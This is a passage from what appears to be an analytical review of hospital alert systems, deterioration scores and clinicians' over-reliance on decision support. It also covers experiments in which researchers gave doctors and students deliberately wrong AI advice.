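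The sizes of the two differences also suggest that stopping drugs was not the main source of any benefit. The alert led doctors to stop a drug in about 5 more patients per 100, and about 2 fewer per 100 had a bad outcome. If the drug changes alone explained this, stopping a drug would have prevented a bad outcome in about 40% of those extra patients, which is implausible. Patients on proton pump inhibitors did somewhat better with the alert, but Wilson and colleagues attributed only about a tenth of that effect to stopping the drug.

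Kidney alerts have looked better in weaker studies. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that 7 of 10 non-randomized studies found better outcomes for patients, while three randomized trials were much less favorable. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a review that pooled the evidence, found that dialysis increased with alerts and deaths did not clearly fall. It also found that patients received fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers after a kidney injury, so the alerts do influence prescribing.

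### Breathing monitors and wearable sensors

Morphine and other opioids slow breathing, and a patient can deteriorate seriously between routine checks of vital signs, which nurses on general wards usually make every four to six hours. These checks can be misleading because waking a patient makes them breathe faster. Extra oxygen can also keep the blood oxygen reading normal while carbon dioxide builds up, so continuous monitors often measure the carbon dioxide in each breath as well as blood oxygen.

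In 2020 Ashish Khanna and colleagues published PRODIGY, a study of 1,335 ward patients who received opioids by injection or infusion. The researchers monitored the patients' breathing continuously but hid the readings from staff. By the study's definition, 46% of the patients had at least one episode of depressed breathing. An alarm for every such episode would have called nurses to nearly half the patients, many of them repeatedly. Because nobody acted on the readings, the study could not show how much harm the alarms would have prevented. Medtronic, which makes such monitors, funded the study.

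Wearable sensors bring the same problem to many more patients. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. Staff consistently recognized deterioration earlier with the sensors, but results for length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed. Nurses reported too many alarms and often had to record the same information twice. The review did not grade the quality of the studies, so its conclusion about earlier recognition may rest partly on weak evidence.

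Sensors could save nurses a lot of work, but answering the alarms could take as much time as the sensors save. One set of vital signs takes a nurse about five minutes, so checking 30 patients every four hours takes 15 hours of nursing time a day. If each patient's sensor set off five alarms a day, and a nurse spent six minutes for each one walking to the bed, checking the patient and recording the result, the 150 alarms would also take 15 hours. They would interrupt nurses who were giving drugs to other patients, too.

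Responding to patterns instead of single readings can reduce alarms. *Effectiveness of Remote Patient Monitoring Equipped With an Early Warning System* reports that more than ten alerts in a day occurred mainly in patients who later went to intensive care. Low oxygen together with an abnormal heart or breathing rate was also at least twice as common in patients who got worse. Counting a day's alerts could help a doctor decide who needs closer observation, but it would be far too slow for a patient who has just had too much morphine and needs the nearest nurse within minutes.

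### Sepsis alerts and antibiotics

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics can save the patient, so many hospitals use alerts that prompt staff to take blood samples, start antibiotics and give fluids. False alarms can expose patients to antibiotics they don't need, some of which harm the kidneys and many of which can cause severe diarrhea.

In 2021 Karandeep Singh's group at the University of Michigan tested Epic's widely used sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model triggered alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Patients had sepsis in only 12% of the stays with alerts, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

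A later Michigan study, published in 2024 by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, tested whether doctors learned anything new from the model. When the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. When they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure was 62%. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood, it was 53%, barely better than chance. The model's score probably rose partly because doctors already suspected sepsis and had begun to order tests and treatment.

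Epic has since revised the model, so these figures may not describe the version hospitals use now. The 2024 study still shows a weakness in how hospitals judge sepsis alerts. A highly accurate model can do little to get antibiotics started sooner if most of its correct warnings come after the doctor has acted.

Newer software may do better by using more of the patient's record. In Hagland's (2026) interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise described a patient whose heart rate climbs from 87 to 125 over six hours. A model could connect that rise with a borderline fever, a nurse's note about vomiting and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. Goettl also worried that companies build such tools without involving nurses, which can make nurses' work harder. Goettl said that a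 hospital redesigning its emergency department should include a triage nurse in the process.

A false or incomplete alert can create extra work for nurses, as happened in one case in Nevada. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that software had flagged a patient for sepsis in an emergency department where a nurse named Adam Hart worked. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but Hart realized that the patient was on dialysis and could not safely take it. A supervising nurse told Hart to follow the protocol anyway, and the patient got a slower infusion only after a doctor stepped in. Hart had to examine the patient, question the instruction and persuade someone with more authority. This single case doesn't show how common such situations are.

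### How much warning the scores give

General deterioration scores do not look for a particular disease or drug effect. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared how well six of these scores predicted death or transfer to intensive care in 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale system. The table shows three of them, each at a high-risk threshold chosen to give about the same specificity.

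| Score | PPV of a high-risk reading | Stays with a high-risk reading | Deteriorations flagged beforehand | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index | 14.5% | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| NEWS | 19.1% | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| eCART, a machine learning model | 23.3% | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours |

NEWS, which needs no computer, outperformed Epic's index, which hundreds of hospitals use. AgileMD, which sells eCART, is among the institutions listed on the study, so independent confirmation of eCART's lead would be valuable. AgileMD had no obvious reason to favor NEWS.

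The one-hour figure for Epic's index includes the patients it never flagged, almost half of the total, whom Edelson and colleagues counted as having zero hours of warning. Patients it did flag often had many hours of warning, although an early alert may have had nothing to do with the later decline. For most of these flagged patients, taking a few minutes to check an alert would make little difference, and the larger problem is that so many other patients get no alert.

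### Four ways to reach a doctor

Even when a score is accurate, the hospital still has to get someone to the patient. Alerts may do little if they go to a person without the time or authority to act. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomized trial of 19,116 patients in which alerts to a ward's nurse manager did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Four American health systems have tried other arrangements.

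| Health system | Who gets the alert | What happens next | Evidence on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente, Northern California | A nurse working remotely | The remote nurse reads the record and calls a response nurse, who examines the patient and contacts the doctor | 16% lower risk after adjustment, in a staggered introduction |
| Stanford | The bedside nurse and the doctor | They meet and work through a checklist | No clear change |
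| Duke | The response team's charge nurse | The team reads the record and examines the patient | None published by April 2026 |
| RWJBarnabas, New Jersey | The rapid response team | The team assesses the patient and decides on treatment | Lower afterward, in a before-and-after study |

Kaiser has the most elaborate arrangement. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that updates each patient's risk every hour and triggers an alert when the chance of deterioration in the next 12 hours reaches 8%. Ward staff do not see the score. Remote nurses screen the alerts and, after calling the hospital, keep checking that staff follow the agreed steps. The response nurses are available around the clock and have no patients of their own, so an alert does not take them away from another patient's medication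 round.

Kaiser introduced the program at 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. The researchers compared 15,487 stays that triggered an alert with 28,462 stays at hospitals without the program that would have triggered one. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients in the first group had died, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjusting for how sick the patients were and for changes over time, Escobar and colleagues estimated that the program prevented about 520 deaths a year, though the true number could be between about 200 and 830.

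This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because hospitals that had not yet started the program served as a comparison over the same period. But Kaiser chose the starting order for 16 of the 19 hospitals on practical grounds, not at random. The researchers found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the lower death rate, and they could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. The program may be hard to copy, because Kaiser spreads the cost of the remote nurses over 21 hospitals.

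*Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* explains that doctors at Stanford move among many units while nurses mostly stay on one. For this reason, when a patient's score on Epic's index reached 65, the software sent both the nurse and the doctor an alert with instructions to discuss the patient. They could then decide, for example, to stop a sedative or change an antibiotic, but the program did not require any particular action.

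In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,938 patients admitted to units with the program. Their main analysis used the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of 65, the alert threshold. A patient who scores 64 is much like one who scores 66, but only the second triggers an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at 65 probably comes from the program.

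At that point, the share of patients who had a cardiac arrest, went to intensive care or needed the rapid response team was 10.4 percentage points lower. The true reduction could plausibly be as small as 1 point or as large as 20. The estimated difference in deaths was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a benefit or harm of several points.

A weakness of Stanford's measure is that it counted calls to the response team as bad outcomes. A nurse and doctor who have just discussed a patient may feel less need to call the team, which improves the result even if the patient is no better. RWJBarnabas, by contrast, treated a rise in such calls as part of its success. Deaths and cardiac arrests would be a fairer basis for comparing the two programs.

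Duke moved its alerts away from ward nurses after an earlier version, based on NEWS, gave them alarm fatigue and did not reduce deaths or unplanned transfers to intensive care, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. Since May 2025, a new model at Duke University Hospital has paged the response team's charge nurse instead, about nine times a day. After each page, the software sends nothing more about that patient for six hours, increased from four at the team's request. The longer pause reduces repeated alarms, but if the charge nurse misses a page, nobody gets another until the pause ends, so Duke needs a person to check that someone has answered, as Kaiser's remote nurses already do.

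At Duke Raleigh Hospital, a rounding nurse receives the page, reads the record and examines the patient. If the patient is getting worse, the nurse calls the response team and speaks with the attending doctor, who has overall charge of the patient. If the concern is less urgent, the nurse tells the bedside nurse and the doctor on first call. This takes more of the nurse's time than forwarding the page, but doctors don't have to handle alerts that the nurse can resolve with a quick look at the patient.

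### What happened at RWJBarnabas

When a patient at RWJBarnabas scores 60 or more on Epic's index, the software texts the rapid response team the main reason for the alert, bypassing the bedside nurse and the attending doctor. RWJBarnabas leaders chose this approach to avoid delays and extra administrative work, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The death rate fell from 23.1% before the program to 18.6% afterward, and the odds of death, adjusted for the patients' risk, fell by 18%. Staff activated the response team in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

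These are large changes, but a before-and-after study can't show how much of the fall in deaths the alerts caused, because other things changed too. RWJBarnabas was finishing its move to Epic's record system while it developed the program. Andy Anderson, its chief medical and quality officer, said it had also reorganized its response teams so that a full team was available at all hours (Southwick, 2026, *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*). The reorganization might have saved lives without any software.

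The mix of high-risk patients could also have changed. Suppose 1,000 stays crossed the threshold before the program and 231 of those patients died. If staff then measured vital signs more often, another 242 patients with brief abnormal readings might cross it and survive. The death rate would fall from 23.1% to 18.6% even though the program had saved nobody. Risk adjustment is meant to correct for this, but it can only use differences that appear in the record. There is no evidence that this happened at RWJBarnabas, and a comparison with hospitals that had not yet started the program would help rule it out.

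The rise in team activations is also too small to easily explain the whole improvement. There were about 12 more activations and 4.5 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk stays. If the extra activations alone were responsible, every three would have prevented more than one death on average. Calling the team earlier for patients it would have seen anyway could account for some of the difference, as could better training.

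The researchers credit the whole program, including staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic messages. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said that the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm". So another hospital should not expect the same result if it only switches on Epic's index and texts an overstretched team.

The closest randomized evidence is also less encouraging. Escobar and colleagues describe a trial by Kollef and colleagues that sent automated alerts to a rapid response team. Patients left the hospital sooner, but the alerts did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. The trial was much smaller than the RWJBarnabas study, so it could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

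### Speed and the bedside nurse's knowledge

When the bedside nurse is busy and the doctor is in surgery, sending alerts straight to the response team brings someone with critical-care training to the patient without waiting for a call back. Reliability may matter more than the minutes saved, since the scores often give hours of warning. Kaiser's program, which has an extra screening step, has stronger evidence of saving lives than the more direct one in New Jersey.

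The bedside nurse often knows why a reading is abnormal. A fast pulse might follow a dose of inhaled albuterol or a walk to the bathroom. Low blood pressure might be normal for a particular patient after the morning's drugs. The nurse can also see danger that a score would not reflect. For instance, if a patient on a beta-blocker and heparin bleeds, the beta-blocker may keep the pulse from rising much, but the nurse can see that the patient is pale and restless.

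A response team that arrives without this information may order unnecessary tests or stop a drug the patient needs. The team can reduce this risk by asking the nurse on arrival, but by then it has already left its other work. Anderson told Southwick that RWJBarnabas tries to avoid too many rapid responses because they distract staff. A simple improvement would be to notify the bedside nurse and the team at the same time, as long as the team can act without waiting for the nurse to reply. None of the four programs has compared this with its own design.

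For opioids, the bedside nurse should get the alarm first, because a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for a team to cross the hospital. The nurse can wake the patient, give oxygen and stop the infusion while a colleague calls for help.

Software can also pass the nurse's judgment on to the doctor. The CONCERN system, which researchers at Columbia University helped develop, tracks when and how often nurses assess a patient. Nurses tend to check more often when they are worried. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the software turns these patterns into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see. Epic's sepsis model apparently picked up suspicions that doctors already had, which was of little use to them, but a nurse's concern may be news to a doctor who has not seen the patient since morning.

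A randomized trial supports this approach. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to CONCERN or usual care. In the CONCERN units, 0.55% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or about one fewer death per 250 patients. Stays were also shorter. None of the four programs has evidence this strong that it reduces deaths, but the trial randomized units rather than individual patients, so differences between the units could have influenced the result.

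CONCERN depends on nurses deciding for themselves when a patient needs an extra check. If wearable sensors replaced many of those checks, the software would have less evidence of nurses' concern, and the hospital would need to test whether its score still worked.

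## Why clinicians accept wrong advice and miss what the software misses

If a sensor tracks a patient's breathing all night, a nurse with five other patients will probably look in on that patient less often. This makes sense while the sensor works. If it fails, the patient can be worse off than with no sensor, because the nurse has skipped the visits that would have revealed the problem. The same risk arises when doctors rely on software to check for drug interactions and pharmacists rely on it to check doses.

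Ordinary hospital data rarely show how large the risk is, because nobody counts the errors that both the software and the staff missed. Good software, such as the Shanghai insulin program, also gives little bad advice, so there are few chances to see whether clinicians would reject it. Researchers therefore give clinicians wrong advice on purpose, in simulations where it can't hurt a patient.

### How reliability weakens checking

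Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention is central to both. People with several tasks give less attention to the one that a machine normally handles well, and more to those they must do themselves.

As barcode scanners get more accurate, nurses find it harder to keep checking labels themselves because they find fewer errors. Suppose a scanner misses a wrong drug once in 10,000 doses, and reading a label carefully takes 20 seconds. A nurse who read every label would read for about 56 hours for each error found. If the scanner missed a wrong drug once in 100 doses, the nurse would find an error after about 33 minutes of reading and would often be reminded why checking was worthwhile.

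Clinicians who skip some checks are therefore not always being complacent. An experiment can show that people missed an error, but it is much harder to establish how much checking would have been reasonable.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, so a second person looking at the same screen may add little protection.

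### Overriding alerts while trusting their absence

Clinicians override most drug alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports an override rate above 90% for interaction alerts across many health systems. The same clinicians can still rely too much on the software.

Research on warnings explains this by measuring two responses separately. Compliance is acting on an alert, while reliance is skipping precautions when no alert appears. A doctor can show very little of one and a great deal of the other.

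In the earlier example, software checks 1,000 orders and flags 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, along with 198 safe ones. Only 4.3% of the alerts are for dangerous orders, while 99.9% of the orders without an alert (792 of 793) are safe. A doctor who dismisses most alerts and rarely double-checks the other orders is responding sensibly to both figures.

The 99.9% is high mainly because 99% of the orders were safe to begin with. It also covers only the dangers that the software checks for. The hospital in Erlangen had switched off 12 of its software's 19 checks, and a doctor who didn't know this could easily take a screen without warnings to mean that an order was safe.

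*A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox, 2020) reports interviews with 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at one English hospital. Participants expected the system to intervene before an error happened and felt that this made them complacent. They also dismissed alerts without thinking, and one junior doctor said, "You just keep clicking the warning off."

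The software's default doses caused similar trouble. One senior doctor described a patient who took 10 milligrams of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. When the team switched from tablets to liquid, the software changed the order to 5 milligrams three times a day, and prescribers sometimes left such defaults unchanged. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that one person can both ignore the software and rely on it in the same shift.

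*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which 60 Israeli students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers, a task resembling airport baggage screening. Before each image, a cue showed whether it probably contained a 3 (red) or probably didn't (green). In two groups, 90% of the green cues were correct. The group whose red cues were 95% correct relied on the green cues, but the group whose red cues were only 75% correct gave the green cues no weight.

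Far fewer than 75% of drug alerts are correct, so if doctors behaved like the students, they would not trust the absence of an alert at all. But the students learned after every image whether the cue had been right. Doctors see false alarms all day and seldom find out about a danger that the software missed. It is also harder for doctors to work without help, because the students could check the grid by looking at it, but a patient on ten drugs has 45 possible pairs of drugs to check.

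Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, conclude that false alarms weaken both responses. If the same is true in hospitals, doctors who see fewer false alarms will also check less when no alert appears. Removing false alarms is still worthwhile if the software catches most dangers, but a hospital that removes alerts should tell its doctors which checks it has turned off.

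### An experiment with 120 medical students

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative experiment on prescribing. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees, about to start work as junior doctors. Each prescribed for nine invented patients in a simulated order-entry system.

Each patient came with a short history and a list of three or eight drugs to order, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. Students could look up any drug in a standard reference built into the system.

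For three patients, the decision support correctly flagged the dangerous drug and nothing else. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one. For the last three, the researchers switched it off and told the students so. They randomly varied which patients came with which kind of support.

The researchers also told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against the drug reference and follow the reference if the two disagreed.

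| What the students did | No decision support | Correct support | Wrong support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe drug being tested | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped students catch most of the errors they would otherwise have missed. When the software failed to flag a dangerous drug, students did much worse than with no software, even though they could open the same reference with one click. Nearly two-thirds of the false alerts led them to withhold a drug the patient needed.

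Longer drug lists made no significant difference to over-reliance, and neither did interruptions in which students had to stop and calculate a dose. This counts somewhat against the theory that over-reliance comes from competing demands on attention, since these students over-relied on the software even with one task and no time limit. However, nearly half missed the errors without any support, so even the short lists may have been hard. The half-finished order also stayed on the screen during an interruption, which made it easy to resume.

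A further analysis of the experiment suggests that students put in less effort when they had decision support. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured the share of their time that students who opened the drug reference spent reading it. The share was 34% without support, 18.2% with correct support and 26.6% with wrong support. Students who missed errors spent a smaller share of their time reading than those who caught them.

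Some of this reduction is harmless, because a correct alert saves the student a search. But students often made errors even after opening the reference. Among those who opened the page that would have revealed the dangerous drug, 46% still prescribed it when the support was wrong, compared with 35% when the support was off. About 46% of those who looked up the subject of a false alert still obeyed the alert. Human factors researchers call this looking without seeing. An earlier analysis found that students who missed dangerous drugs were under less mental strain than those who caught them, which also suggests low effort rather than overload.

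The percentages are unlikely to apply to working doctors, who know more about drugs than students and are responsible for real patients. On the other hand, every scenario contained exactly one dangerous drug, and students who noticed this would have had a reason to keep looking. Dangerous orders are much rarer on a ward, where doctors also have less time. The software was wrong for half the patients it covered, so students who noticed an error early may have trusted it less than doctors trust a system that is usually right.

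The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the software's two mistakes. Students who missed the dangerous drug had usually just dealt with a false alert about another drug, and some may have assumed that they had found the problem.

### When flawed software is still better than none

The calculation below uses figures from Lyell and colleagues to estimate how good decision support has to be before it prevents more errors than it causes. They did not make this estimate themselves.

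Let *c* be the share of dangerous orders that the software flags. The students missed 8.3% of the flagged errors and 77.8% of the unflagged ones, so the share they would miss overall is:

0.083 × *c* + 0.778 × (1 − *c*)

Without software they missed 49.1%. The two are equal when:

*c* = (0.778 − 0.491) ÷ (0.778 − 0.083) = 0.41

The software therefore reduces missed errors if it catches more than about 41% of all errors. In the 2019 test of hospitals' order-entry systems, the software caught an average of 85% of errors in basic checks and 56.6% in advanced ones. At those rates, the students would have missed about 19% and 38% of errors, compared with 49.1% without software. If the software had caught only 30%, they would have missed about 57%.

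The result depends on how people behave. It would be worse if doctors trusted the software so completely that they never caught an error it missed, because the break-even point would rise to about 56%, roughly where the advanced checks scored.

Alert fatigue would do more damage. The students saw no more than one planned alert per patient and followed nearly all the correct ones. If doctors with alert fatigue dismissed 40% of correct alerts but otherwise behaved like the students, the software would have to catch about 76% of errors to do as much good as harm. If they dismissed half, it would do more harm than good however many errors it caught. To judge the value of a check, a hospital therefore has to know both how accurate it is and whether doctors still read the alerts.

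The calculation leaves out the harm from false alerts. A student who withheld a safe anticoagulant because of such an alert might have left the patient at risk of a clot.

### Experienced doctors and bad doses

Doctors with experience in intensive care resisted bad advice much better than the students. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 of them in a simulated intensive care room in London with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure. They then saw a dose recommendation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from AI. Two of the six recommendations were far too high or too low. One was a sharp increase in norepinephrine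 for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

The doctors then had to say whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure is that doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe advice, but it counts those who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion as rejecting it. That definition is too broad, because doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice.

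Even 83% may be higher than hospitals should expect. The doctors knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients, they had no time pressure, and the direct question about stopping the machine was a prompt to look for danger. They still let through about 13 of 76 recommendations that the researchers considered extreme. They may have disagreed with the researchers about some of these. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which comes from the same experiment, reports 93% agreement when other doctors rated the recommendations as safe or unsafe beforehand.

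In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. This changed only two decisions, but in both, a junior doctor who had stopped an unsafe dose agreed to let it through. Colleagues are usually a safeguard against mistakes, but in these cases the nurse passed on the software's mistake.

A larger trial gives a more favorable view of imperfect advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a real AI model on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. They estimated that it chose fluids and blood pressure drugs better overall than the treating doctors did, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. A doctor who learned to trust the model on ordinary patients would have trusted it too much in those cases.

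The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical care physicians. For each case, five experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible plans, and the top-rated ones counted as optimal. Physicians chose an optimal plan 47.1% of the time without help and 56.3% of the time when the software recommended a single treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal plan only 31.8% of the time.

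The physicians therefore corrected a good deal of bad advice. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a plan close to it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different choice about blood pressure drugs. These plans were optimal far more often than plans further from the recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues think that advice the physicians disagreed with made them reconsider the patient. Only seven participants described anything like this in their comments, so the explanation remains tentative.

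Physicians also over-relied on the software to some extent. They chose its exact recommendation 26.8% of the time when they could see it, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't, and the increase was not clearly smaller for bad recommendations than for good ones.

Doctors can also resist wrong advice about antibiotics. In 2024, William Bolton and colleagues gave 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals 12 cases and asked whether each patient could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. When the AI advice was wrong, the clinicians often kept to their own decision. But overall, decision support made them less likely to switch patients to oral antibiotics, and half of them did not think the AI had changed their decisions. People may therefore underestimate how much such advice affects them.

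The three experiments, all on medication, suggest that experienced clinicians catch most advice that is plainly wrong. But in each one the advice was on the screen, where a doctor could compare it with their own plan. The students did worst when the software failed to warn them and they had no advice to disagree with. None of the three experiments tested experienced clinicians in that situation, which ordinary prescribing software creates many times a day.

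### Wrong advice from language models

The clearest experiments on over-reliance on language models concern diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians.

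Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores in the other cases, the average loss in the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

The effect is large, given that the doctors had just learned about the danger and did not have to use the advice. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. It also doesn't show how doctors would respond to a language model's mistake about a drug. A wrong dose may be easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis, because the doctor can compare it with a usual range, but a plausible reason for continuing an unsuitable drug might be just as persuasive as a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

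### What reduces over-reliance

Lyell and colleagues warn that people are less likely to notice the failures of a highly accurate system, but on their figures greater accuracy is still worth having. If the software catches 85% of dangerous orders, the students miss about 19% overall. If it catches 95%, they miss about 13%, even if they come to trust it so much that they never catch an error it missed.

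Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias, and the students in Australia over-relied on the software even after they were explicitly told to verify it. According to Lyell and colleagues, earlier attempts to help people by exposing them to automation failures, teaching them about the bias or prompting them to verify had little success. The physicians in Pakistan took a 20-hour course, which is far more preparation than most hospital staff will get, but it was not enough to prevent automation bias. Because all of them took the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

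More specific instructions might work better. The researchers in Australia did not tell students which kinds of error the software checked for, so the students could not know which errors to focus on themselves. A hospital could tell its doctors that the software checks for interactions but does not check everything, such as whether a dose suits the patient's diagnosis. This would cost little, but none of these experiments tested it.

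**Explanations.** Many developers hope that showing the reasons for the software's advice will help people spot mistakes. In the London simulation, doctors looked at the AI screen about 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at the explanations or return more often to the chart or monitor. The British clinicians in the antibiotic study opened the AI's explanations only 9% of the time.

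In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Explanations may still help a hospital investigate an error later, but on this evidence they are poor protection against errors at the bedside.

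*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing pharmacists how sure the software is, using one narrow medication task. Thirty American pharmacists compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected each one. Half of them used an AI that only showed which features of the pill matched. The other half also saw a chart of the probability the AI assigned to each possible drug. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

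| Situation | No AI | AI without probabilities | AI with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI rejects them | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI approves them | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI approves them | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI rejects them | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

There is very little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that showing probabilities protected pharmacists when the AI approved the wrong pills. Each pharmacist saw only two such approvals, so the accuracy rates of 83.3% and 76.7% amount to 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30.

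The chart more clearly made pharmacists cautious, even when they didn't need to be. Suppose the AI is always right and 1.5% of 10,000 bottles contain the wrong pills, which is about the real rate of dispensing errors that Lester and colleagues cite. Pharmacists who saw the probabilities would catch about six more wrong bottles and reject about 500 more correct ones. Rechecking about 80 bottles to stop one error may be worthwhile if a recheck is quick. The number of rechecks per error is probably lower in practice, because pharmacists would expect fewer errors than in the experiment, where nearly a quarter of the bottles were wrong.

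The most promising result comes from a trial in diagnosis that warned physicians about the advice itself. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested 72 physicians trained in using AI, with six cases. The researchers inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light. Each rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9.

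The physicians received both kinds of information, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light for each case probably mattered more, since it pointed to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. If so, the physicians improved because they had a second check, and its value depends on whether the other models make the same mistakes as the first. Other models may detect errors that researchers insert on purpose more easily than errors that language models tend to share. A similar warning for drug advice should therefore draw on something independent of the models, such as a fixed dose rule or a new blood test.

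Sivaraman and colleagues found that it did not help to have the software list several treatments to consider, or only treatments to avoid, instead of recommending one. They had expected both formats to make physicians think more for themselves. Physicians given the list of treatments to avoid chose optimally 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those given a single recommendation (56.3%). They also avoided good treatments that the software had wrongly put on the list. Many wanted to know what to do rather than what not to do.

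**Deciding before seeing the advice.** A doctor who has already chosen a dose can compare it with the software's suggestion. Lester and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed less with an AI when they made their own decision before seeing its advice. They agreed less whether the AI was right or wrong, so deciding first also makes good advice less effective. All the doctors in the London simulation chose their doses first, which may partly explain why they stopped so much unsafe advice. But they changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases, and the simulation had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

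For most drug orders, prescribers already decide first, because an alert appears only once they have chosen a drug. But the software shows default doses and calculated infusion rates before the prescriber has chosen a number. For a few high-risk drugs, a hospital could ask doctors to enter their own dose before seeing the suggested one. This would be hard to justify for every order, because the suggestion is often right and doctors have little time.

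### Whether clinicians lose their skills

Relying on software could also make clinicians worse at working without it. They might forget skills they once had, or never learn them if they start their careers with software. This would make over-reliance more dangerous, because a doctor who suspects that the software is wrong would be less able to confirm it.

For medication, the evidence is very limited. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, which concerns an English hospital, raises the possibility that alerts harm prescribers' knowledge. The experiment with medical students compared the same students with and without support on one occasion, so it shows how they behaved while they had the software, but not how months of use would affect them.

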